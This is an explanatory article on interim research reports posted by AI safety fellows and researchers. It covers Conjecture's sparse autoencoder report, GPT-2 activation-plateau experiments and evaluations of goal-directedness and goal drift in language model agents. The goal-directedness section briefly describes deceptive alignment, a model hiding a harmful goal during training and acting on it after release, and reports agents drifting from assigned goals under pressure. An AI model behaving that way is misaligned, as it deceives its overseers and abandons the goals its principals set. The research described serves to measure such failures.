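# Interim research reports in AI safety fellowships

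## What an interim research report is and how fellowships produce them

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, an interim research report is a public post of partial results from an ongoing project, which its authors label as unfinished. The label goes at the front of the title, usually in square brackets. These posts appear on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers publish without peer review and readers reply in the comments. Some authors are staff at companies or research organisations. Others are fellows, newcomers who spend a few months on a project under an experienced mentor in programmes such as MATS, SPAR and LASR Labs.

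According to the EA Forum's entry *LessWrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in March 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, starting it with essays he had first written for the blog Overcoming Bias. The Alignment Forum publishes technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers of both sites can vote and comment on posts, but no referee reviews a post before it appears, so an author can publish as soon as it is written, at any stage of the project. Readers therefore rely on the author to tell them how far the project has got, and the label "interim research report" is one way to do that.

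### Four labelled posts

At least four posts carry the label. The earliest is Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from December 2022. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, researchers at the London AI company, had tested a method for separating the many properties that a neural network represents at once. The method worked on artificial data but gave unclear results on a small language model. They wrote that the post was "not intended to be a polished research product", left out their code to save effort, and ended with a list of possible reasons why the results differed.

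Two more followed in July 2024, thirteen days apart. On 5 July, *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* described early experiments on how a language model's output changes when a researcher disturbs its internal activity. Stefan Heimersheim, who wrote it, worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and had advice from a colleague, Jake Mendel. He introduces the post as a "part-report / part-proposal" and asks for "any comment finding mistakes or trivial explanations". In the methods appendix, he lists kinds of disturbance that he says the report does not use yet.

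On 18 July, Arike and colleagues' *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* presented four weeks of work from MATS on how well language models pursue a goal given in a prompt. They invited critiques, especially from anyone who thought they were measuring the wrong thing. They also planned to expand their two sets of tests from 10 and 12 tasks to between 50 and 100 each.

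The fourth post, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* (2025), has the prefix without the brackets. It studies a language model that, after training on risky choices, also describes itself as risk-seeking. The post reports one finding from earlier work that it failed to reproduce and could not fully explain, but it doesn't ask for comments or list next steps. It names no fellowship or employer.

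A strict definition can therefore include only the prefix and the partial results. Three of the four posts also invite comments and include a plan for further work, so these features are typical but not required. The label is used for projects at different stages. Arike's team had been working for a month, while Heimersheim had already written one report on the same project in March 2024 and collected comments on it. The Conjecture team had a positive result but doubted that anyone could afford to apply the method to the largest models, and said only that they would "probably continue".

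Some titles contain the phrase "interim research report" only because they refer to another report. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), for example, introduces slides that follow up the Conjecture post. Anyone counting interim reports by searching for the phrase has to remove such titles by hand.

### How rare the label is

Only four posts in about two and a half years had the label, and it is also rare among fellowship posts. LessWrong's *MATS Program* page lists posts with the site's MATS tag. By late July 2026 it listed roughly 335, and only one, the report by Arike and colleagues, had the label. The list also includes application notices, retrospectives and essays on decision theory, which could hardly be interim reports, but even if half the list were excluded, well under 1% of the remaining posts would have the label. None of the four labelled posts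 came from SPAR.

A complete search of both forums might find a few more reports than these four, but it would have to find many more to justify calling the practice a norm among fellows. Only one of the four clearly came out of a fellowship. In a second, posted just before a fellowship, Heimersheim announced that a team at LASR Labs would take up the proposal over the following three months.

The label probably spread within a small group of colleagues around Apollo Research, which explains it better than a custom among fellows. Three of the four reports trace back to this group. In the acknowledgements, Heimersheim thanks Braun and Sharkey, who co-wrote the 2022 report, for feedback, and also thanks Marius Hobbhahn, who mentored Arike's team at MATS. Apollo has a tie to the fellowships too. One former fellow wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS" in a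 survey that the programme published as the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024).

### Similar formats under other names

Few posts carry the label, but the same LessWrong list shows that fellows and their mentors also share early work under many other names. One title from July 2025 ends with "MATS project summary for feedback" in brackets, which is close to calling the post an interim report. Others from 2024 to 2026 begin with "[Research log]", "[Research Note]" or "Research update", and several include the phrases "initial findings" or "preliminary explorations". A group of MATS participants published a "status report" as early as August 2022. By contrast, four titles on the list begin with "[Paper]", which indicates that the post is based on a finished manuscript.

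These names are used loosely. A "research note" may describe a small study that its authors consider finished, and an untitled draft of an idea may be far less settled than anything labeled preliminary. It is therefore impossible to tell from titles alone how many of the 335 posts were written mid-project, and how often fellows post mid-project remains unknown.

Established research groups also publish interim reports. Later posts that link to the Conjecture report include a June 2023 "[Research Update]" on sparse autoencoders and the first "Progress Update" from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published in April 2024. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network.) The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes an ongoing series called *Circuits Updates*. These are collections of short notes on work in progress,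 which the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

That request covers the whole series, so individual notes don't need to repeat it. On the forums, each author decides whether to include a warning and how to phrase it. Researchers use the results either way. Heimersheim, for example, expected one of the planned experiments to work because an Anthropic researcher had reported a similar provisional result in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*.

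### The fellowship calendar

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22. Its name long stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security". According to its home page, the autumn 2026 round offers fellows 12 weeks of research at the MATS offices in Berkeley and London, after which they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The main programme is full-time. Fellows settle on a research direction with a mentor and work more independently as the weeks go by. They also have workshops and talks. MATS has grown fast. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 63 scholars, as the programme then called its fellows, and 20 mentors in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. For the next cohort, in the summer of 2024, MATS reports about 90 scholars, 40 mentors and a ten-week research phase.

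Arike's team belonged to that summer cohort. Posting after four weeks of a ten-week programme leaves a team time to act on readers' comments. A team that waits for finished results will often not have them when the programme ends. MATS reported in a review of its 2024 extension that some scholars were still far from having publishable work at that point.

The extension gives fellows a second reason to have something to show. According to MATS, it is open to fellows who have shown strong research potential in the main programme, it starts about two weeks after that programme ends, and roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts were accepted. The decision must therefore fall near the end of the ten or twelve weeks, when many projects have produced little beyond first results. A fellow can point to a public post as one piece of evidence of their potential. This second reason is an inference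 from the dates. MATS does not list such a post among its conditions for the extension, and mentors can judge their fellows' work directly.

Fellows in the early cohorts had to draft a research proposal and prepare a five-minute talk, which together contain most of the material for a forum post. The proposal provides the motivation and the plan, and the talk provides the first results, so writing the post should take little extra work. However, one former fellow complained in the MATS survey that the proposal and talk "took quite a bit of time away from research", and a post that invites criticism takes more time because somebody has to answer the comments.

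SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, works on a lighter schedule. It is run by the nonprofit Kairos, and LessWrong's *SPAR Program* page describes it as part-time and remote. *Agustin Covarrubias's Quick takes*, which announced the deadline for the autumn 2026 round, called it the biggest research programme in AI safety. SPAR advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026, most of them requiring 5 to 20 hours a week, and it does not require earlier research experience. A round lasts about three months and ends with a public demo day. The one in December 2025 was held online and presented over 90 projects.

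Halfway through three months, a SPAR participant working five hours a week has put in a little over thirty hours, less than a full-time fellow works in one week. Even at twenty hours a week, the total is about 130, somewhat less than a member of Arike's team could have worked in four weeks. Many SPAR projects may therefore have too little to report at the midpoint, which would partly explain why none of the known labelled posts came from SPAR.

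SPAR has nonetheless asked for writing at the midpoint. An older version of its website says it would organise midterm and final reports and a closing poster session for participants, but it is unclear whether the current programme still requires the reports. A midterm report serves a different purpose from a forum post. It lets organisers and mentors check that a project is progressing as planned, and the team can be frank about a dead end without strangers reading it. A team can turn the report into a forum post with an afternoon's editing if it chooses to, but the post will then reach people who know nothing about the project and may cite what they find.

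LASR Labs, a London programme, puts its fellows into small teams, each on a project that a supervisor proposes. The one post connected with LASR that is labelled an interim report appeared before the team's three months began, whereas Arike's team at MATS wrote during the fellowship about work it had begun there. Heimersheim ran the experiments alone and used the post to tell other researchers what the LASR team would be doing and to invite anyone with similar plans to get in touch. A report of this sort gives incoming fellows a tested starting point, along with any objections readers raise.

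### What former fellows publish

The best available figures on what MATS fellows go on to publish come from the programme's survey of its alumni, which it ran in early to mid 2024. MATS approached everyone from its first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people answered, 46% of the total. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during the programme or since. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%, ahead of conference and journal papers. (The summary leaves open whether the 45% refers to all respondents or only to those who had published.)

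More than half of the alumni did not answer the survey, and those who had published something may well have been more likely to reply. The true share could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of the missing alumni had published, to about 85%, if all of them had. The survey also predates the much larger cohorts of recent years. It does establish that a forum post was a normal way for early fellows to publish, and that MATS counted such posts as publications.

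Of the respondents, 78% thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 24% reported that it had brought publication forward by at least a month. Only 8% described the resulting work as of "much higher" quality. These are guesses about what would have happened without the programme, but they are more consistent with it getting research written up sooner than with it making the research better.

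The survey's published categories do not separate interim reports from other LessWrong posts, so a post could be a polished summary of a conference paper, an essay, or a note from week four. Not every respondent considered a post much of an achievement. One, who had about ten project ideas, hoped to work on questions that would feed into what other people were doing, rather than produce a write-up that would get some upvotes on LessWrong and then be forgotten.

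## Spreading a result early and establishing who was first

Other researchers repeated the main experiment from Conjecture's December 2022 report within six months, and two much larger studies had used the same method within ten months. This is a well-documented example of what early posting can achieve, but it shows the practice in a favorable light, since people remember the report because its method caught on.

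### The problem and the method

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers want to use these numbers to learn what the network has detected about the input, for example that a word is a surname. They call each such property a feature, and usually picture it as a direction in the space of possible activations. Features are hard to find by looking at single neurons, each of which supplies one number in the list, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

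A likely cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time. But superposition hampers researchers, because many standard methods for extracting directions find at most as many as there are dimensions.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. To check whether it found the right directions, they tested it on artificial activations made from known features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding up a few of them at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, as they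 expected in a real network.

For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes one coefficient $c_j$ for each of its $m$ dictionary elements and adds up the elements in those proportions to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises, in essence,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|c_j|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the size of each coefficient, which encourages the autoencoder to use few elements, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. Neither term depends on the true features, so the autoencoder could have reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions, and the team thought this quite possible.

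They scored recovery by mean max cosine similarity. For each of the $n$ true features $f_i$, they found the learned element $d_j$ that pointed most nearly the same way, and then averaged:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\cos(f_i,d_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose there are two true features. If the dictionary contains one exactly and its closest element to the other is 60 degrees away, the score is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. Extra elements don't lower the score, so a dictionary full of duplicates can still score close to 1. The team pointed out this weakness themselves.

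### What worked, and why they posted

The autoencoder recovered nearly all the features in the artificial data. With a dictionary of the right size, any $\alpha$ between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 worked. Dictionaries up to eight times too large worked almost as well with suitable penalties, so a researcher would not need to know the number of features in advance.

There is no list of a real language model's true features to compare with, so the team devised three indirect signs of success. Elements that never activate should appear once the dictionary is larger than necessary. Both parts of the loss should stay flat over a range of good penalties. Dictionaries of different sizes should contain matching features if they have found the true ones, because there are many incorrect sets they could have found instead. All three signs were useful on the artificial data.

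The team trained a small six-layer language model on Wikipedia text. In the layer they took as representative, even the largest dictionaries had no inactive elements, the loss showed no clear peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features. The dictionaries might have been too small, the training might have been too short, or real features might not have fixed directions.

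Conjecture's researchers posted before they could explain their language model results, mainly to spread the news that a very simple method was enough, at least on artificial data. Neither they nor others working on the problem had been sure it would be. They wanted others to start building on the result while they looked for the explanation, and they hoped for early feedback. Posting early was reasonable because the result on artificial data stands whatever the language model turns out to be doing. The case for including the language model results is weaker, and Sharkey later regretted one tentative figure among them, of over 100,000 features.

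### Who took it up

*Minor sparse coding update*, the team's own follow-up, came out on 30 April 2023, although Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done most of the work in January and February. They used a much smaller language model, with a width of 16 instead of 256, and artificial data with eight features per dimension instead of two. The plots for the language model and the artificial data now looked much more alike. The team suspected that they had badly undertrained the earlier autoencoders. They estimated, very tentatively, that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label, including one that was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

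On 2 June 2023 another group posted a replication of the experiments on artificial data and published its code. The original code belonged to Conjecture, so until then anyone using the method had to write their own. The replicators planned to continue in the weeks before a round of MATS, and a MATS participant, Pierre Peigné, had already found a way to speed up the early part of training. Although the original report came from a company, fellows and prospective fellows were among the first to work with it.

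In September 2023 a team supervised by Sharkey released the manuscript of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2024. The team applied the method to real language models and tested the features with automated interpretability scores. On 4 October 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a more detailed study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 elements on 8 billion sets of activations.

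Huben's team clearly followed the report's lead. One member said so in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, three days after the Anthropic paper, and thought Anthropic had done the same, but did not know how directly. Bricken and colleagues call their autoencoder similar to Sharkey's, and mention interim reports that "independently investigated" the approach. A comment under the original post supports their account. An Anthropic researcher wrote there that the company had recently been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders, but had not tried the three indirect signs. Bricken had also commented on the report before it appeared. So Anthropic may have picked up some useful tests from the report, but it already had the basic idea.

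### A mistake in the penalty

Reuse also revealed an error in the formula above, which divides the L1 penalty by $m$, the size of the dictionary. If a researcher makes the dictionary four times larger and keeps the data the same, reconstructing the data still takes the same few features, so the coefficients should add up to about the same total. But the formula now divides that total by a number four times as large, so it penalizes each unit of activation only a quarter as much. The researcher has to raise $\alpha$ fourfold to restore the pressure towards few active elements.

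Conjecture's team had noticed that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, and presented this as a complication that forced them to search over both settings at once. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that adding useless elements to a dictionary should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, unless the loss was being scaled somewhere. Sharkey confirmed that the loss was scaled by averaging, which accounted for at least part of the complication. Sharkey also corrected the description of the method, which had left the averaging out, and defended the choice as practical.

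Sharkey came to see the scaling as a mistake only later, and credits Logan Smith, who found that it did harm when trying to use the method while working on the paper with Huben. Steiner, a reader, had suspected the scaling from reasoning about a plot, and could have checked directly if the code had been public.

### Months gained, and who came first

After both papers were out, Sharkey reviewed the post and estimated that it had probably sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. Sharkey also saw the uptake as partial support for Conjecture's disputed policy of publishing quickly. The range is wide and has no calculation behind it, and authors are poorly placed to judge their own influence. A larger problem is that nobody knows when Huben's team would have started without the post, or how far Anthropic's work would have got by then. The gain could plausibly have been a few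 months or close to zero.

The order of publication is much easier to establish. Another reviewer of the post had described the work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. After Sharkey pointed to the dates, the reviewer apologised for confusing the chronology and was "now more impressed". The corrected review describes the report as an early paper that Anthropic then built on. The dates show that the report was published first, but they don't establish who had the idea first or whether Anthropic relied on the report. The Anthropic researcher's comment shows that the company was already at work when the report appeared.

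Sparse autoencoders had become a popular tool by January 2025. That month, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that their quality scores were broadly similar for trained and random networks. The paper cites the 2022 report among the sources of the method. A year later *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that again uses artificial data with known features, reproduced several weaknesses that sparse autoencoders had already shown on language models, including poor detection of known concepts and good reconstruction without good features.

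### When sharing early pays

Posting a result early secures priority, the recognition for having reported it first, but researchers also have a reason to wait, because a post helps their rivals with the next step. Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, illustrates this with the laser. By the summer of 1958, Schawlow and Townes had worked out how a laser could function, and they published the idea before building one. This secured them the patent over Gould, a rival who applied a few months later, but it also started a race to build the device, which another physicist, Maiman, won in May 1960.

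Boyer models two equally able scientists who work through the same steps in the same order and care only about their own credit. Whoever publishes a step first gets the credit for it, and publication immediately lets the other scientist catch up. When all steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, publishing each step as soon as it is finished is better for a scientist than waiting to publish everything at the end.

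A simplified case with two hard steps, worth $v_1$ and $v_2$, shows why publishing early can be better. Suppose scientist A has finished the first step and B has not. If A publishes, A gets $v_1$ and then has an even chance at the second step, for an expected total of $v_1+v_2/2$. If A keeps quiet, there is an even chance that A finishes the second step before B finishes the first, and gets $v_1+v_2$. Otherwise B publishes the first step, and A is left with an even chance at the second, worth $v_2/2$. The expected total from keeping quiet is therefore $v_1/2+3v_2/4$. If each step is worth 1, A can expect 1.5 from publishing and 1.25 from keeping quiet. Keeping quiet is better only if the second step is worth more than twice the first.

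Boyer's exact threshold is $v_2>\frac{2-p}{1-p}\,v_1$, where $p$ is the chance of completing a step in one period. When research is hard, $p$ is small and the factor multiplying $v_1$ is about two. The same factor applies to difficulty, so if both steps earn equal credit, A should wait when the second is more than about twice as easy as the first.

Two of Boyer's variations fit fellowships well. In one, the race ends at a deadline, as when scientists compete for a new position, and publishing equal steps immediately is still the better choice. A fellow who will soon apply for an extension is in a similar situation. In the other, a new journal starts accepting half-steps for half the credit, and scientists should then publish those too. LessWrong accepts partial steps of any size, but readers won't necessarily give half-steps half the credit.

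*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) extends the analysis to any number of scientists, who may work at different speeds. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that scientists share their findings.) The philosopher Michael Strevens had argued that the race for priority gives scientists every reason to keep their work secret until a discovery is complete, so they would share earlier only if they agreed among themselves to do so. Heesen replies that scientists can claim credit for intermediate results, and proves that self-interested scientists will all share at every stage if earlier stages earn at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as later ones.

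In one of Heesen's examples, two stages carry 16 points of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both share, they can expect 24 and 8 points. Either would lose by withholding while the other shares, with the faster one dropping to 23.25 and the slower one to 5.75. In a second example, the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first and earns the same credit. Both can expect 16 points if they share, but either can expect 17 by withholding while the other shares, so both end up withholding. Heesen concedes that real credit often follows a result's importance rather than its difficulty, and that whoever completes the last stage may get an outsized share. The argument also covers only results substantial enough to earn credit. Scientists share smaller things, such as raw data and details of method, much less reliably.

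By these standards, Sharkey's team at Conjecture had good selfish reasons to wait. Finding interpretable features in a real language model would probably earn more than twice the credit of a result on artificial data, and the team wrote that the remaining work was probably not a major effort. They posted anyway because they wanted the field to move faster, a motive missing from both models. They still received some credit, since later papers cite the report and Sharkey co-authored one of the two studies that took the next step. Both models also assume that a published step is correct and that rivals can use all of it immediately. Sharkey's rivals got a flawed penalty and no code, so they needed more time to catch up than in either model.

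### An experiment on early disclosure

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested the trade-off in a programming contest. Over two weeks, 733 members of the platform TopCoder could compete for $6,000 in prizes by writing software to annotate genetic sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided them into three groups of nearly equal size and similar skill. In the closed group, nobody saw anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, everyone could see each submission immediately, and half of the prize money went to people whose code the winners said they had used. The third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second.

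| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort, as the theory predicts. Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed group, and they submitted less than a third as much code and tried fewer approaches. Those who answered a survey reported working 10.0 hours on average, against 14.1 in the closed group. Yet the open group produced the best program, because its members studied each other's code and improved on the most promising versions. Its median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

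Boudreau and Lakhani ran each condition only once, and they warn that the better result under openness may not carry over to other settings. They are more confident that early disclosure weakens incentives and narrows the search but makes reuse easier. The third group is closest to a fellowship team that posts partway through its project. It had nearly as much variety as the closed group and a better top score, though with a single trial this is only suggestive.

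An automatic test scored every program in the contest, so participants in the open group knew which code was worth copying. Interpretability results posted on a forum have no such test. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an autoencoder was working, and found none that satisfied them. A fellow choosing a project in the summer of 2023 could read that sparse autoencoders recovered features from artificial data, but had no score to show whether another method would do better on a real model.

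## Getting feedback while a project can still change

Fellows can ask their mentors for advice, but a mentor has usually helped choose the project and tends to share its assumptions. Readers of a public post may know of an earlier paper that both fellow and mentor missed, or see a mundane explanation for an exciting result. They are also more likely than a mentor who approved the project to doubt that the question is worth asking. A team that hears such a doubt before it finishes its experiments can change them, rather than only list the doubt as a limitation.

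Authors get useful comments only if they say what they want checked, someone with the right knowledge finds time to read the post, and the project still has enough time to change. Authors can also correct a preliminary result by continuing the work, and other researchers can correct it by building on it. Two of the labelled reports, both from July 2024, drew thoughtful comments, but most of the corrections to each came from later experiments.

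### Four weeks into a study of goals

Arike's team at MATS defined goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome. They wanted to measure it partly because of deceptive alignment, where a model could hide a harmful goal during training and act on it after release. Only a model that is good at pursuing goals could do this.

In the first simulated environment, the model being tested played a buyer with a budget, and GPT-3.5 Turbo played the seller. The buyer earned the difference between an item's asking price and the price it paid. Each of the ten tasks added a different complication, such as a budget that covered only half the goods, nonsensical descriptions, or goods that included the solar system. In one task, the buyer learned that the seller would accept only offers above the asking price, so any purchase would lose value. Both models tested made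 such offers anyway.

In the second environment, the model ran a business and had to pick the most profitable decisions it could afford. Some decisions had a fixed profit, while others had one good and one bad possible outcome, with stated probabilities. In several of the twelve tasks, the most profitable option was illegal, unethical or harmful to outsiders. For five tasks, the team also wrote a version that required planning ahead, because some early choices would rule out better ones later.

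The team compared GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the business simulation, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than random choice, and GPT-4o did better still. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by overspending, while GPT-4o made fewer than one. Having to plan ahead clearly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance, but it noticeably affected GPT-4o's on only two of the five tasks.

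These results describe models from mid-2024, and the tests were already almost too easy, since GPT-4o scored very high on most of them. It did badly on two business tasks in which the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values. The team suspected that GPT-4o's safety training was responsible. If so, the low scores don't distinguish a model that refuses an illegal deal from one that is too weak to find it.

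### An objection after two weeks of silence

Nobody answered the team's request for criticism for about two weeks. Then a reader who had only skimmed the post wrote a long objection, thinking that some feedback might be better than none. The team had roughly four weeks of the programme left by then.

The commenter thought that the tests mainly measured how well a model achieves a goal when prompted to. That was reasonable to study, but it was a poor match for the worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model develops a goal of its own. The main justification the commenter saw was that models that pursue goals in their written reasoning might give early warning of models that do so without writing anything down, which would be much more dangerous. The commenter also asked whether the tests added much to existing agent benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which tests models on software engineering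 problems, and suggested that a narrower question with a clear link to safety might be better, such as how models handle conflicting goals.

One author replied that written reasoning could matter in its own right. Future systems might, like current ones, be able to perform only a limited number of reasoning steps without writing them down, probably too few for dangerous planning. The author thought that goals models develop by themselves would be interesting but hard to study. On existing benchmarks, the author said the team planned to break goal-directedness into separate abilities, such as coherence and generalisation to unfamiliar situations, and score each one, but conceded that the post should have made this clearer.

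The commenter agreed that these were their points of disagreement, and asked for a specific story of the catastrophe the work was meant to prevent. Another member of the team described a capable model that passes the standard tests while its ability to pursue goals goes unnoticed. They expected that a model able to pursue its own goals would also pursue goals given in a prompt, and admitted that being wrong about this would be "a major limitation" of the tests.

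The post did not explain what the tests were supposed to add or state an assumption that their relevance depended on. The exchange brought out both, though it did not correct any results.

### From goal-directedness to goal drift

The team's eventual paper was quite different from the plan. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, October 2025) studied how far a model strays from its assigned goal over a long task.

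| | Plan in July 2024 | Paper in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Negotiation and business management | Stock trading |
| Size | 50 to 100 tasks in each environment | Four settings of one simulation |
| Quantity measured | Several abilities behind goal-directedness | Goal drift only |
| Source of the model's goal | Prompt | Prompt |
| Code | Withheld | Public |

The model manages a portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news articles push it towards profit. In some runs it first has to pursue profit for a while and then switch back. Arike and colleagues measure how much less of the budget the model invests in line with its goal than it does when nothing pushes it away. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. All four models they tested drifted to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal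 for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

As the commenter advised, the paper addresses a narrower question and puts goals in conflict. Arike and colleagues also distinguish their measure from benchmarks of general ability. But the July post already included plans to put much more pressure on models to abandon their goals. In the comments, the team said it was now developing longer tasks and wanted to test conflicting goals. That reply came after the objection, so it doesn't show whether the team had those plans before the commenter objected.

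In an earlier version of the paper, *Technical Report* (2025), the team thanks four people for feedback on the manuscript and does not mention the forum discussion. The safest reading is that the change came from the team's own further work, perhaps prompted in part by the comment. The team did not make the change that the commenter's main objection called for. The goals still come from prompts, which the team lists as a limitation. It says limitations of this kind are why it released a technical report rather than a complete benchmark.

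Other researchers later found a weakness in the new test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026), a project with authors from SPAR and MATS, ran newer models in the same simulation. With the original prompt, some models stated the right goal but still scored above zero for drift, apparently because the prompt left unclear whether they also had to sell stocks they already held. A more explicit prompt let GPT-5-mini follow the goal consistently but helped most of the other models little or not at all. Some of the measured drift may therefore be confusion about the instructions.

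With the clearer prompt, all the newer models almost completely resisted the emails and news over 30 steps. But when Menon and colleagues had them take over from an older model that had already drifted, many drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

### Two experiments on GPT-2

Heimersheim instead asked to hear about mistakes, trivial explanations and earlier literature. The report tested a prediction about superposition, in which features overlap and each active feature also slightly activates others. Hänni, Mendel and two colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that a network computing with overlapping features has to suppress this noise. If so, small disturbances should have little effect on the model's output unless they point along a feature.

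Heimersheim tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, using texts of ten tokens. Both experiments changed the activations at an early layer and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed.

In the first experiment, Heimersheim started from a real activation and turned it in a random direction. The predictions barely changed until it had turned by about 40 degrees, a flat stretch called an activation plateau. When Heimersheim started from artificial activations, which were random numbers with the same averages and correlations as real ones, the predictions began to change at once.

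The second experiment always started from a real activation and compared the effects of pushing it in different directions. The predictions changed sooner when Heimersheim pushed the activation towards another real activation than towards an artificial one. Heimersheim's explanation was that two real activations differ in at most a few hundred features, so a push from one to the other is concentrated on those features and soon overcomes the noise suppression, while a random push is spread over many thousands.

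A reader called Lawrence, probably Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theory, offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require superposition. A model that works well has to give similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be stable around any real activation. And if a model reads information along particular directions, a random push will hardly change what it reads, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other. Lawrence saw the results mainly as a check that the measuring techniques worked.

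Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether the model used superposition, but thought that Lawrence had described the stability without explaining how the model achieves it. The effect might have arisen only in the last step, when the model turns activations into predictions. Heimersheim ran a quick test, disturbing the last layer instead of an early one, and the difference between the real and random cases disappeared, which counts against that explanation. Lawrence's comment was the kind of feedback requested in the report, since it weakened the interpretation and led Heimersheim to report another test. It did not address the more serious problem, which was in the second experiment.

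### The flawed baseline

To move an activation $x$ towards a target $t$, Heimersheim added a multiple of the difference between them. Leaving aside the rescaling of lengths, the result is

$$x+\alpha(t-x)=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,t$$

An activation moved a quarter of the way to the target has also lost a quarter of its original content. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of adding new content and erasing the original.

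Lee, who ran the new experiments with advice from Heimersheim, posted on 6 September 2024 that the baselines for sensitive directions "were flawed" for this reason (Lee, 2024). The paper that followed, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), replaces the direction $t-x$ with the difference between two other activations, $t_1-t_2$, which removes the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim tried this with real and artificial activations. Both versions changed the predictions less than the old directions did, and the difference in effect between real and artificial activations almost disappeared.

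The erasure was present on both sides of the original comparison, so it is not obvious why it would make real targets look more effective than artificial ones. Lee and Heimersheim show that the gap depends on the erasure, but they don't explain how. They also disturbed a later layer than the one in the July report, so their experiment is not an exact repeat. Heimersheim writes only that the baseline may largely explain the difference.

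The new baseline also helped explain a finding by Wes Gurnee, that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions far more than a random error of the same size did. Compared with the new baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally harmful, although the results varied between layers.

The same researchers made this correction in further work with a new collaborator, Lee. They found the flaw because Lee wanted to test the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Those directions do not involve subtracting the original activation, so comparing them with the old baseline would have been unfair.

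Heimersheim then added a note to the July report, just above the relevant plot, saying that he was now less confident in the sensitive-directions result. The summary at the top still says that both predictions hold, so someone who reads only the summary will miss the note.

### What later studies kept

The team at LASR Labs produced two papers in September 2024, both with Heimersheim as a co-author. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied the plateaus in newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The team gradually changed a model's activation for one text into its activation for an unrelated text. The output typically stayed nearly the same, jumped, and then settled again. Untrained models showed no such jump, and the jump became sharper with training and with model size. These results support the plateau finding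 but don't distinguish between Heimersheim's explanation and Lawrence's, because an untrained model has learned neither to suppress noise nor to give correct answers.

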